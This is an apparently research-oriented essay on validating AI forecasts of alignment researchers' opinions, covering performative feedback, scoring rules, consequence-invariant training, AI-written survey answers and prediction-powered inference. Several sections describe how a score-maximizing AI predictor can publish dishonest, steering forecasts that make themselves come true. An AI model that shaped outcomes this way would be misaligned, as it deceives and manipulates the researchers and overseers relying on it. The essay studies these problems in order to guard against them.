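*Performative feedback* is the effect of a published forecast on the judgments it forecasts. For example, someone might quote a forecast in a safety case, a colleague might post it on a forum, and panelists might read it there before the next survey. The survey would then compare the forecast with opinions that the forecast helped to form. Sealing the forecast prevents this, but a forecast is harder to keep from panelists when a team is using it.

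Suppose half of the panel in the running example would agree without seeing a forecast, but the team publishes a forecast of 70% agreement a month before the survey. Opinion moves 40% of the way towards the forecast, so the survey finds 58% agreement. The forecast seems to be off by 12 points, although it was 20 points above the agreement the survey would have found without it.

Write s for the share that would have agreed without the forecast, F for the forecast, and d for *deference*, the fraction of the distance that opinion moves:

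Survey result: s + d(F − s)
Apparent error: F − s − d(F − s) = (1 − d)(F − s)

The more the panel defers, the more accurate the predictor looks. The last column of the table shows what happens to a baseline forecast of 52% that nobody published:

| Deference | Survey result | Predictor's apparent error | Baseline's apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20 points | 2 points |
| 0.4 | 58% | 12 points | 6 points |
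| 0.8 | 66% | 4 points | 14 points |
| 1 | 70% | 0 points | 18 points |

Once deference passes 0.55, the predictor beats a baseline that was ten times closer to the panel's own opinion.

A team that knew d could calculate s. With d = 0.4, s is (58 − 0.4 × 70)/0.6 = 50%. If the team wrongly assumed that d was 0.2, it would get 55%, and if it assumed 0.6, it would get 40%. Nobody seems to have measured d for alignment researchers reading an AI system's forecast. In the recession experiment that Haaland and colleagues review, people at first moved about a third of the way towards a professional forecast, but much of that effect soon faded. Deference could also be negative. If researchers resented the forecast and moved away from it by a fifth of the distance, the survey would show 46% and the predictor would look worse than it was.

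Researchers can reasonably move towards their colleagues' opinion, since their colleagues' agreement is some evidence. But here they moved towards a mistaken estimate of that opinion, and their answers now carry less independent information about the question.

### Forecasts that stay correct once people know them

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people's reactions can make them false (recounted in Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). In 1954, *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, and a paper on election forecasts by Herbert Simon showed that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it.

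The proof for a single percentage uses a plot of the survey result against the published forecast, both from 0 to 100%, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal because no result is below 0%, and it ends on or below the diagonal because no result is above 100%. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. A forecast at that point, called a *fixed point*, is still correct after everyone has read it. In the running example, the curve is the line 50 + 0.4(F − 50), which crosses the diagonal at 50%, so a forecast of 50% is correct whether or not it is published.

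Finding a fixed point is harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecasters need to know the whole curve, including how far people will believe them. In Grunberg and Modigliani's market model, the correct forecast depends on how far people believe it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist at all, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data.

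Perdomo proves that a forecaster can learn to be calibrated without knowing the curve, even if it has jumps, by publishing many forecasts and adjusting to the results. But an alignment team could hardly rely on this guarantee, because a small field can answer only a limited number of surveys. The paper's bound requires about 25,000 published forecasts to ensure an error below five percentage points with 95% confidence, even for the weakest version, in which only the average forecast has to match the average outcome. That is a worst-case figure, and far fewer might be enough in practice.

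### Stable and optimal forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its modern form. A predictor is *performatively stable* if no alternative would have scored better on the outcomes that the predictor's forecasts produced. It is *performatively optimal* if no alternative would have scored better when each is judged on the outcomes its own forecasts would have produced.

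The two can differ. Take the statement "at least half of the panel will agree", and suppose it has a 70% chance of coming true if nobody publishes a forecast. If the team publishes a probability q, the chance becomes 0.7 + 0.2(q − 0.5). These numbers fit the paper's example of a biased coin:

| Published probability | Actual chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
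| 83% (optimal) | 77% | 0.183 |

When the stable forecast is published, the event happens as often as the forecast implies. The optimal forecast overstates the event's chance by almost seven percentage points but scores better, because the exaggeration pushes the event closer to certainty, and nearly certain events are easier to forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues also show when ordinary retraining leads to a stable forecast. In the running example, a team that published each survey's result as its next forecast would publish 70%, then 58%, 53% and 51%, and eventually settle at 50%. This happens only if each new panel would have split evenly without seeing a forecast. If the first forecast has permanently changed the field's opinion, the second survey's result will be 58% again, and the team will think its corrected forecast of 58% was perfect.

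### Several forecasts that would all come true

The line in the running example crosses the diagonal only once, because each extra point in the forecast adds just 0.4 points to the result. Stronger bandwagon effects can produce several crossings. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, illustrate this with a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it publishes probability p, the actual chance of a run is:

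p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

| Published | 10% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 10% | 25% | 48% | 60% | 72% | 90% | 95% |

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true, but 60% is a tipping point. If the newspaper started at 50% and then kept publishing the latest actual figure, its forecasts would drift down to 10%, and if it started at 70%, they would climb to 90%.

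If the same curve described the chance that most alignment researchers will agree with a claim about AI, researchers could settle on either side of the question depending on which forecast they read first. The team could not detect this problem with calibration checks.

How likely a published forecast is to change the experts' answers depends on how researchers react to one another. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy are hermits. In his model, if nearly everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a public forecast can be correct even where no correct private forecast exists. With a good number of hermits, the result depends much less on the forecast. Alignment has both kinds of people, but five-point answers from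 a single survey can't show the proportion of each.

A forecast can also be self-confirming and useless. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can settle on the forecast with the worst performative score. Perdomo gives a simple example in which the chance of an event is always one percentage point above the published probability if that probability is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single published probability is correct, but a forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and just above 50% is right on average. The expected squared error is 0.25, about the worst possible here. Publishing 0% or 100% would have made the outcome almost certain and reduced the error to 0.01.

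### When a proper scoring rule rewards steering

A proper scoring rule is meant to give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The proof assumes that the forecaster can't affect the event, an assumption that *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces to John McCarthy, who stated it explicitly in 1956. In the bank example, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have an expected Brier score of 0.09, while an honest 60% has 0.24 (lower is better). An AI system that maximized its expected performance would therefore have a reason to avoid publishing 60%. It would do even better by publishing 100%, which has an expected score of 0.054 although the actual chance would then be only 95%.

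Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast is dishonest even though exactly one honest forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is at the edge of the scale.

The size of the distortion depends on the forecaster's influence. For a yes-or-no event scored with the Brier score, the gap between the published and actual probability is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the coin example, that limit is 0.2 × 33 ≈ 7 points, which is the gap in the table. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, matching the panel's five-point scale. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual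 probabilities was 0.10, and in a quarter of cases it was above 0.138.

Other scoring rules help only partly. For yes-or-no events, a suitable rule can make the distortion as small as the organiser likes, but it makes the stakes wildly uneven, so a model trained with it might become much less precise near 50% than near 67%. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the distortion arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reached similar conclusions about manipulation and proposed a simple class of rules that discourages it, but again only for yes-or-no events.

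These results apply to a forecaster that accounts for its own influence, which a language model prompted for a percentage may not do. The concern matters in practice if developers train a predictor on the record of its published forecasts, because training would then favour any habit that improved the score, including exaggeration.

### Training that ignores consequences

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest holding the outcome fixed while choosing the forecast that fits it best, so that a forecaster trained this way gains nothing by changing the outcome. LawZero's design for Scientist AI builds on the same idea, which LawZero calls *consequence-invariance*. LawZero illustrates the problem with a footballer who predicts Brazil's result while playing for Brazil. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and playing badly.

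In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues require that training never reward, penalize or select a predictor for the effects of releasing its answers. Developers train it on a fixed set of records and can't choose between saved versions by comparing their accuracy after release. The alignment team usually keeps whichever version did best in the last survey, which would break this rule if panelists had seen the forecasts before answering.

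The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. Code around it, called the scaffold, can query it for the probability of an event if a given number is released. The scaffold then looks for a number that the predictor would still give if that number were released, which is a fixed point in the 1954 sense. If several exist, the scaffold chooses by explicit rules that people can inspect, and if none exists, it can release the number that comes closest. For the bank curve, someone would have to write a rule for choosing among 10%, 60% and 90%, and if the curve described researchers' opinions, that rule would determine what the field ends up believing.

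One of the paper's examples shows why checking accuracy isn't enough. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published probability of "up" becomes the actual probability as long as it is between 25% and 75%. A predictor could steer the number towards 10 by forecasting 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above, and its forecasts would all be perfectly calibrated. Consequence-invariance would rule this out, because the predictor would have to treat plus 10 and minus 10 alike, but it would still allow steering towards zero, which favours neither positive nor negative numbers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the formal requirement is hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and they leave its exact relation to the informal rule for later work.

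Even if the training works as intended, an honest forecast still influences its readers. Suppose the predictor wrongly estimates that 70% of the panel would agree without seeing a forecast. The number would pass the scaffold's test, because the predictor also estimates that publishing 70% would leave agreement at 70%. The team publishes it, and the panel's actual agreement moves from 50% to 58%. This affects the researchers in the same way as if the predictor had been rewarded for shifting their opinions.

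The survey result can then enter the next predictor's training data, because Bengio and colleagues allow the records for a later training run to include observed effects of a release. The predictor could learn that 58% of researchers agree without learning why. Organisers could reduce this risk by recording whether respondents had seen a forecast and keeping that information with the published result.

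### Slower routes from the predictor to the panel

Experts may also answer surveys with AI help, so the model that made a forecast can influence the survey that tests it, even if the forecast is sealed. Suppose a tenth of the panel submits answers from an assistant built on the same model as the predictor, and the assistant always picks "agree". The survey then shows 55% agreement instead of 50%, and the 70% forecast seems to be off by 15 points instead of 20. If 34% of the panel did this, the survey would show 67% and the forecast would seem to be off by only 3 points.

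It is unclear how often experts answer surveys with language models, because most available figures come from paid online workers. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, cite a survey in which 34% of participants on a large crowdsourcing platform admitted using language models for open-ended questions. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, checked 250 people's answers to a mid-2025 privacy survey for traces such as pasted text, and found suspected AI use in fewer than 10% of responses on Prolific and more than 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) examined a survey about programmers' work and found supposedly personal stories that were identical to other participants' answers. Alignment researchers care more about the questions than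 most crowdworkers do, but they are also busy and use language models all day.

AI-written survey responses are hard to detect when they come from the most capable tools. Wang and colleagues had AI agents imitate real respondents to three surveys, including *Nature*'s 2019 survey of PhD students. Given one agent and one human, the best existing detectors rated the agent as more likely to be AI only about 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A method based on behaviour across the whole form, such as answering too many optional questions or writing answers of similar length, reached 75%. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of humans, it caught about 28% of the agents. At those rates, a team with six agent-written forms among sixty would catch one or two and wrongly flag about three honest researchers. The method also needs several open-ended questions, so it wouldn't work on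 a form with only five-point scales.

A simpler measure is to ask people not to use AI. No one in Xu and Malkin's Prolific group appeared to use AI after being asked not to, but so few used it without the request that the drop could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste reduced AI use on Mechanical Turk but also lowered the quality of the answers. An alignment survey could ask respondents to answer unaided, then ask at the end whether they did.

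Forecasts can also influence what experts publish. A researcher drafting an essay might use the predictor to check what colleagues think, then tone down a claim that the forecast suggests they would reject. Readers would take the essay as evidence of the author's opinion, and so would a team that checks forecasts against publications. Co-authors who consulted the same predictor could seem to support each other independently.

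Predicted verdicts can also enter later training data. Someone summarizing "The model predicts that 70% of researchers would agree" can easily shorten it to "70% of researchers agree." Labelling the shortened sentence as a communication act, as LawZero proposes, would stop the next predictor from treating it as fact, but the predictor could still treat it as evidence of what researchers think.

These routes matter most when shifts in opinion last. Suppose every new predictor forecasts 20 points above current opinion, and deference stays at 0.4. Over three rounds, expert opinion would rise from 50% to 58%, 66% and then 74%, although nobody had learned anything new about AI. The forecast error would be 12 points in every survey.

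### Countermeasures and their costs

Sealing a forecast until the survey closes removes the direct effect of publication. But a team usually wants a forecast to help it make a decision, and nobody can act on a forecast while it is sealed. The team could show it only to the people making the decision. In a field this small, some of them will be on the panel or work with panelists, so the team should log who has seen the forecast and leave them out of the test. Sealing also can't remove the influence of forecasts the team published earlier on related questions.

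If the forecast is already public, the team can look for researchers who haven't seen it. The team should ask researchers whether they have seen it after they answer, because asking first might prompt them to look it up. But those who have seen the forecast probably already differed from those who haven't, so a gap between the two groups' answers doesn't measure deference to the forecast.

Randomized disclosure does. The team shows the forecast to a random half of the panel and withholds it from the other half. If 58% of those who saw it agree, compared with 50% of the others, estimated deference is:

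(58 − 50)/(70 − 50) = 0.4

The team can also test the forecast against the answers of the half that didn't see it, though with thirty answers instead of sixty, the standard error of the share rises from about 6.5 to 9 points. Measuring deference takes far more data. With thirty researchers in each group, the difference between the shares has a standard error of about 13 points, so a pull of 8 points would be too small to detect on one question. Over forty questions, with a fresh random draw for each, the standard error of the average difference would fall to about 2 points. If the forecasts always missed by 20 points in the same direction, the team could then estimate deference to within about plus or minus 0.2. Questions on which the forecast was correct wouldn't help measure deference, because deferring to the forecast wouldn't change the share.

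Forty questions would take each researcher well over an hour, and panelists who had seen the forecasts would be less useful for later tests. If any of them shared the numbers with the group that hadn't seen them, the test would underestimate deference. A team with two predictors could show each group a different real forecast of the same question. This would separate the effect of the specific number from the effect of seeing any forecast, without deceiving the panel.

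A team could also publish the reasons the predictor expects researchers to give on each side, without any percentages. Readers who change their minds would at least be responding to an argument they can examine. But a list with five reasons for a claim and one against it hints at the percentage, and a well-written reason can persuade people even if it is wrong. The team would still have to keep the percentages in a sealed file, because reasons alone can't be scored for calibration.

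## When to ask the researchers and when to rely on the forecast

A team with a tested predictor still has to decide, for each new question, whether to use the forecast or ask researchers. The forecast is faster and usually far cheaper. A predictor can answer a thousand questions in minutes, so a team could forecast how researchers would react to every claim in a long safety case, even though most of those claims are not worth surveying researchers about. It can also answer counterfactual questions that no panel has time for, but those forecasts are hard to test.

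Hullman and colleagues list other advantages that social scientists have claimed for simulated respondents: they don't get tired, and they can stand in for people who are hard to recruit. Both would help in alignment, where experts are few and busy. A researcher answering the ninetieth question on a form is probably tired, and the previous eighty-nine may have influenced the answer. A predictor can forecast a thousand questions without getting tired or letting earlier questions affect later ones.

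A predictor's freedom from social pressure is a weaker advantage, because the predictor forecasts the answers of people who could offend their employers. If company researchers soften their answers to be tactful, an accurate forecast will reflect the softened answers. The team could ask for a forecast of what the researchers would say anonymously, but it could only test that forecast with an anonymous survey.

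### The price of an answer

TASTE gives an idea of what considered answers cost. Four researchers judged the proposals for each question, and every group of five questions took each of them two and a half hours, including discussion:

45 questions / 5 = 9 groups of questions
9 groups × 4 researchers × 2.5 hours = 90 hours
90 hours / 135 proposals = 40 minutes per proposal

This plan allowed for 1,080 overall scores, and the researchers gave 1,071, so they evidently did nearly all of the work. The 90 hours don't include recruiting people or building the rating form. Baig and colleagues collected the ratings from March to June 2026. Only 92 pairs remained after filtering, so each usable comparison took about an hour of researchers' time.

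Asking a model is much cheaper than asking researchers. Baig and colleagues needed four answers from a model for each pair. If each answer uses 5,000 tokens (word fragments), the top of the range for the leading models, and tokens cost $50 per million, a pair costs $1. The human labels cost about $98 per pair if researchers earn $100 an hour. But even the best model matched those labels much less often than other researchers did.

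The model's price is also a small part of what a trustworthy forecast costs. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) works through an example with made-up prices. A survey that compares two wordings needs 1,000 people for each, at $8 per person, or $16,000. With a model, the organisers pay 500 people to calibrate it and buy 3,246 model answers at $0.002 each:

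500 × $8 + 3,246 × $0.002 = $4,000 + $6.49

This saves about 75%, and nearly all of the remaining money goes to people. If model answers cost a hundred times as much, the saving would fall only to 71%. But if the model fails its final validation, the design is invalid and the organisers can't use the result.

An alignment team can't save research time by forecasting researchers' answers to a single question, because it would rarely find 500 researchers to calibrate the model. Asking 60 researchers to spend two minutes each on a question takes two hours of research time. That is worth spending on an important question, but asking them a thousand questions would take 2,000 hours. Forecasting therefore saves research time when there are many questions and the team can check a sample of them.

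### What researchers provide besides a verdict

When asked for a verdict, researchers often give more, including arguments that nobody has written down. In the TASTE dispute about whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces, one researcher cited evidence that jailbroken models sometimes lie, which suggested that the probabilities a model gives its own words might reveal a jailbreak. A team that had only forecast which proposal he preferred would have missed this lead. Respondents can also suggest questions the organiser forgot, as Paul Beame did when he proposed adding SETH to Gasarch's poll. Even a perfect forecast of the poll's multiple-choice answers would not have included that suggestion.

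Researchers also know about work that hasn't been published yet. TASTE instructed its raters not to mark a proposal down because they knew someone was already working on the idea, since Claude could not have known about unpublished work. This was fair to the model, but a team choosing its next project would want raters to mark such a proposal down, because learning that another group had nearly finished the same experiment could save the team months.

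Sometimes the most useful reply is that the question is confused. CaML clarified its poll on AI and suffering after hearing from the panel that answered it. A predictor that only fills in percentages will do so even when the question is badly worded.

Being asked can also change an expert's mind. For example, Emery Cooper's critique ratings changed noticeably when she rechecked them alone. A predictor might forecast that change, but the researcher won't do the thinking if nobody asks. That thinking may be worth more than the answer if it leads to an experiment or a paper.

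A person can also take responsibility for an answer. Baig and colleagues used models to write the proposals, help with code and draft some of the text, but they state that they reviewed this work and take responsibility for the paper. A release decision likewise needs someone whom others can question and who has something to lose by being careless. A forecast can't be held accountable in this way, and an anonymous panel is less accountable than a named reviewer.

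The value of a first reaction is clearest when an idea is new. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues generated 40 research proposals with a language model and entered the two they considered best in the first round of selection for the Anthropic Fellows Program. They didn't tell the selectors that a model had written the proposals, and nobody noticed. One proposal came 37th out of 74. The other, on changing the format of a model's reasoning so that it more faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer, came last. Two proposals are only anecdotal evidence, but three people who knew the program well had picked the last-place proposal as one of their two favourites. Showing it to their colleagues was a much better way to learn the colleagues' opinion than relying on their own judgment.

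### Which of these a predictor could forecast

A good predictor could forecast some of these contributions, and a team can test how well. The easiest case is the reply that a question is confused. If the survey offers "question badly put" as an answer, the predictor can forecast how many people will choose it. It could beat experts at this, judging by how badly philosophers predicted such replies in the PhilPapers Metasurvey.

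The team can test forecasts of arguments by having the predictor list the reasons researchers are likely to give, then sealing the list. Panelists explain their answers in a sentence or two, and two coders who haven't seen the list group these explanations into distinct reasons before comparing them with it. The list needs a maximum length, say twenty reasons, because a predictor could otherwise cover everything by listing hundreds. Suppose the panel gives 25 distinct reasons and the list includes 17 of them, or 68%. The content of the eight missed reasons matters more than the coverage, because if any of them would have changed the team's decision, the forecast could not have replaced asking the researchers.

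TASTE already tests forecasts of reactions to new ideas, because the proposals were newly written when the researchers judged them. Baig and colleagues' breakdown suggests that disagreement among the researchers doesn't alone explain the models' poor results. On 63 of the 92 pairs, most of the comparisons with researchers outside the original discussion agreed with the label, and on 16 most disagreed. Claude Fable 5 matched the label on 64% of the 63 and 56% of the 16, so it got more than a third of the choices wrong even where researchers from separate discussions mostly agreed.

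Experts' answers are harder to predict when they depend on a company's unpublished evidence. A predictor may infer that such evidence exists, but it usually has no information about what the evidence shows. The team can measure the effect on accuracy by asking panelists, after they answer, whether they relied on anything unpublished. If the predictor is much less accurate for those who say yes, the team should ask insiders about similar questions.

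When researchers need to take responsibility for a judgment, a forecast can't replace asking them, and no test of its accuracy is needed to establish this. Even if a forecast correctly predicts that 38 out of 40 researchers would sign a safety assessment, none of them has yet signed it or taken responsibility for it.

### When simulated answers support a conclusion

Hullman and colleagues' *This human study did not involve human subjects* examines when researchers can draw valid conclusions about people from a model's answers. Researchers often show that a model matches human answers on some questions and then trust it on related ones. The paper calls this heuristic validation and argues that it can't rule out systematic bias, even when the match is very good.

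It would be safe to replace people's answers with the model's if the test questions have not leaked into the training data and the replacement does not change the averages that determine the result. High overall accuracy does not ensure the second condition. Suppose a model overestimates agreement by 5 percentage points among safety researchers and underestimates it by 5 points among academics. If the panel has equal numbers of each, the forecast for the whole panel is exactly right, but the forecast gap between the groups is off by 10 points. A team that wanted to know whether the groups disagree could easily get the wrong answer.

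Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation study in which a model labelled 90% of items correctly. When the researchers used those labels in a regression, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Hullman and colleagues also point out that the condition on averages is circular, because a researcher who could be confident that it held would no longer need the simulation.

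This standard is meant for studies that test a hypothesis and would be excessive for a team deciding which of thirty ideas to discuss. Hullman and colleagues consider it less risky to simulate first and then check the promising results with people. An alignment team could use forecasts this way to find the claims in a safety case that researchers are most likely to reject, then ask a panel about those claims. It could also test a draft survey on a model to find ambiguous wording before taking researchers' time. But the team might consider only the questions that a model handles well and wrongly believe it has covered the whole subject.

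For firm conclusions, the paper recommends statistical calibration, which combines many predictions with a smaller set of human answers that reveal the predictions' errors.

### Correcting a thousand forecasts with fifty answers

The best-known method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. To estimate an average, *prediction-powered inference* takes the average forecast over all questions and adds the average error on the few that people have answered. Suppose a team's AI agents have made 1,000 conceptual claims in a year, and the team wants to know what share of alignment researchers would accept the average claim. The predictor forecasts all 1,000, and the team puts a random 50 to a panel:

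Average forecast for all 1,000 claims: 64%
Average forecast for the 50 claims: 66%
Average real agreement with the 50 claims: 58%
Average error (real minus forecast): 58 − 66 = −8 points
Corrected estimate: 64 − 8 = 56%

The estimate is slightly below the panel's 58% because the predictor predicted slightly more support for these 50 claims than for the rest. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the "difference estimator". It is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the predictor is, as long as the team draws the 50 claims at random and the predictor has not been trained on the panel's answers.

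A bad predictor can still make the estimate less precise. Suppose that real agreement and the forecasts both vary from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 20 points. If they correlate at 0.6, the errors have a standard deviation of:

√(20² + 20² − 2 × 0.6 × 20 × 20) ≈ 17.9 points

This is slightly less than 20, so the forecasts help a little. At a correlation of 0.3, the errors have a standard deviation of 23.7 points, and the team would do better to ignore the forecasts and average the panel's answers.

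Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this problem by giving the forecasts a weight, w:

Estimate = real average for the 50 + w × (forecast average for all − forecast average for the 50)

With w = 1 this is the original method, and with w = 0 it ignores the forecasts. When there are many more forecasts than real answers, the best weight is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations, or 0.6 in the example. The tuned estimate is 58 + 0.6 × (64 − 66) = 56.8%. Its variance is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 times that of the panel's answers alone, so 50 real answers are worth:

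50 / (1 − 0.6²) ≈ 78 real answers

At a correlation of 0.3, they are worth 50 / (1 − 0.3²) ≈ 55. (An "answer" here is the whole panel's verdict on one claim.)

| Correlation between forecasts and real answers | Worth of 50 answers, original method | Worth of 50 answers, tuned method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 36 | 55 |
| 0.6 | 63 | 78 |
| 0.9 | 250 | 263 |

The tuned figures assume that the team knows the best weight, but in practice it has to estimate the weight from the same 50 answers. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, tuning with an estimated weight helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of real answers. This threshold is about 0.14 for 50 answers but 0.35 for ten, so a team with very few answers may be better off without the forecasts. Under the same assumptions, estimating the weight lowers the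 78 in the table to about 75.

Mani and colleagues also found that the usual confidence intervals tend to be too narrow when the same answers determine both the weight and the estimate. The team can avoid this by calculating the weight on half the answers, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. With 50 answers, the correlation then has to exceed about 0.21.

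In real surveys, the gains have been closer to the 0.3 row than to the 0.6 row. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) treats human answers as the gold standard and predictions as extra observations that may be uninformative. Hullman and colleagues report that when Broska's team added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, the combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), Krsteski, Russo and colleagues used 100 human answers to social surveys and increased the effective sample size by up to 14%. Both gains correspond to a correlation of about 0.35.

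These studies predicted noisy individual answers, so forecasts of a panel's average might do better. If the correlation were 0.6, a team could survey 64 claims and get the same precision as surveying 100. If each claim takes two researcher-hours, that would save 72 hours. At a correlation of 0.35, the team would save about 24 hours.

Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers with enough human answers to estimate the errors reliably would be just as happy using those answers alone. For averages, they often would. In the example, the panel's 50 answers give a 95% interval of about 5.5 points on either side, and adding a forecast with a correlation of 0.6 narrows it to about 4.4. Few teams would build a predictor just to narrow the interval by about one point on either side. The predictor is mainly attractive because it also gives a forecast for each of the 950 claims that nobody was going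 to ask the panel about.

### What the correction does not correct

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average but not the individual verdicts. The team could subtract 8 points from every forecast, turning a 70% into a 62%, but the errors would still have a standard deviation of about 18 points. Real agreement on a question with a corrected forecast of 62% could easily be 45% or 80%.

Subtracting the average error can make some forecasts worse. Suppose the predictor is 16 points too high on claims about AI systems' goals and exactly right on claims about monitoring, with equal numbers of each. Subtracting the average error of 8 points leaves the forecasts about goals 8 points too high and makes those about monitoring 8 points too low. Hullman and colleagues describe methods that estimate how the error depends on the type of question, but these need enough real answers of each type.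 With 50 answers split evenly among ten topics, each topic has five, and the standard error of its correction would be 17.9/√5, or 8 points, which is as large as the average correction.

The real answers can still show how far to trust a single forecast. Suppose the team has asked a panel 40 randomly chosen questions and ranked the predictor's errors by size. Another question from the same list is equally likely to fall anywhere in this ranking, so the chance that its error will be larger than the fourth largest is 4/41, or about 10%. If the fourth-largest error was 30 points, the team can give each unchecked forecast a margin of 30 points either way and expect the panel's answer to fall within it about nine times out of ten. That rate is an average over the list and may be too optimistic for any particular topic. The margin is also wide, running from 32% to 92% for a forecast of 62%, which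 is useful to know before relying on that forecast.

### Deciding question by question

Suppose 1,000 conceptual questions come up in a year and the field can answer 100 of them. After setting aside everything that an experiment could settle, the team could proceed as follows:

1. Seal a forecast for every question, including those that will certainly go to the panel.
2. Ask people if a wrong answer could do serious harm, or if someone must be accountable for the answer.
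3. Ask people if the question concerns a new idea, meaning that it has no close relative in earlier surveys or depends on something that happened after the predictor's training cutoff.
4. Ask people if the forecast shows a split panel, or a share close to the point at which the decision would change.
5. Draw a random sample of the remaining questions and ask people those too, as an audit.
6. Use the forecast for the rest, together with the typical error from the audit.

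For steps 2 and 4, the team can compare the cost of asking with the expected cost of a wrong forecast. Suppose it will go ahead with a plan if at least half of the panel would agree, and asking costs $2,000 including the organiser's time. If forecasts have already had their average error removed and what remains is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 18 points, then:

| Forecast agreement | Chance that most of the panel would not agree | Ask if a wrong decision would cost more than |
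|---|---|---|
| 55% | 39% | $5,000 |
| 70% | 13% | $15,000 |
| 90% | 1.3% | $150,000 |

A 70% forecast is good enough for choosing a two-week side project, but even a 90% forecast is not good enough for releasing a model. The calculation assumes that the team would follow the panel's majority and that the panel's answer is worth following. It also leaves out everything else researchers provide when asked, so it understates the value of asking them about new ideas.

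Step 4 depends on the predictor detecting when researchers are split, but language models tend to understate disagreement. Some divisive questions will therefore look settled and reach the panel only through the audit, so the audit should include questions on which the forecast looks safe, even though asking them will often seem like a waste of time.

The team has to seal the forecasts before it draws the audit questions at random, so that nobody can leave out the doubtful ones. Panelists shouldn't know which questions belong to the audit, because they might take less care over them. The team also has to keep the audit separate from the questions it chose deliberately. Suppose it chooses 60 difficult questions and audits 40 of the other 940. The forecasts average 20 points too high on the difficult questions and 6 points too high in the audit. If the 940 forecasts average 66%, subtracting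 the audit's 6 points gives a corrected average of 60%. Pooling all 100 errors would instead subtract 14.4 points and give 51.6%, which is too low because 60 of those errors come from the difficult questions.

In this example, the 100 questions would take about 200 researcher-hours at two minutes per answer, compared with 2,000 hours for the whole list. At ten minutes per answer, which is how long TASTE's raters spent on each proposal, they would take 1,000 hours and the whole list 10,000. A team that wants carefully considered answers may therefore have to ask fewer people or fewer questions.

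The team should decide in advance what audit result would make it stop relying on forecasts. For example, it could return to asking people if more than 8 of the 40 audited forecasts miss by over 30 points. If the true rate of such misses is 10%, this rule will raise a false alarm less than 2% of the time. If the rate has risen to 30%, perhaps because expert opinion has changed since the predictor was trained, the rule will detect the problem about 89% of the time.

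Anyone who passes on one of the remaining forecasts should state that no researcher has answered the question and include the audit's margin of error. Otherwise a colleague who reads "62% of alignment researchers agree" in a safety case has no reason to suspect that the figure is a forecast and not a survey result.
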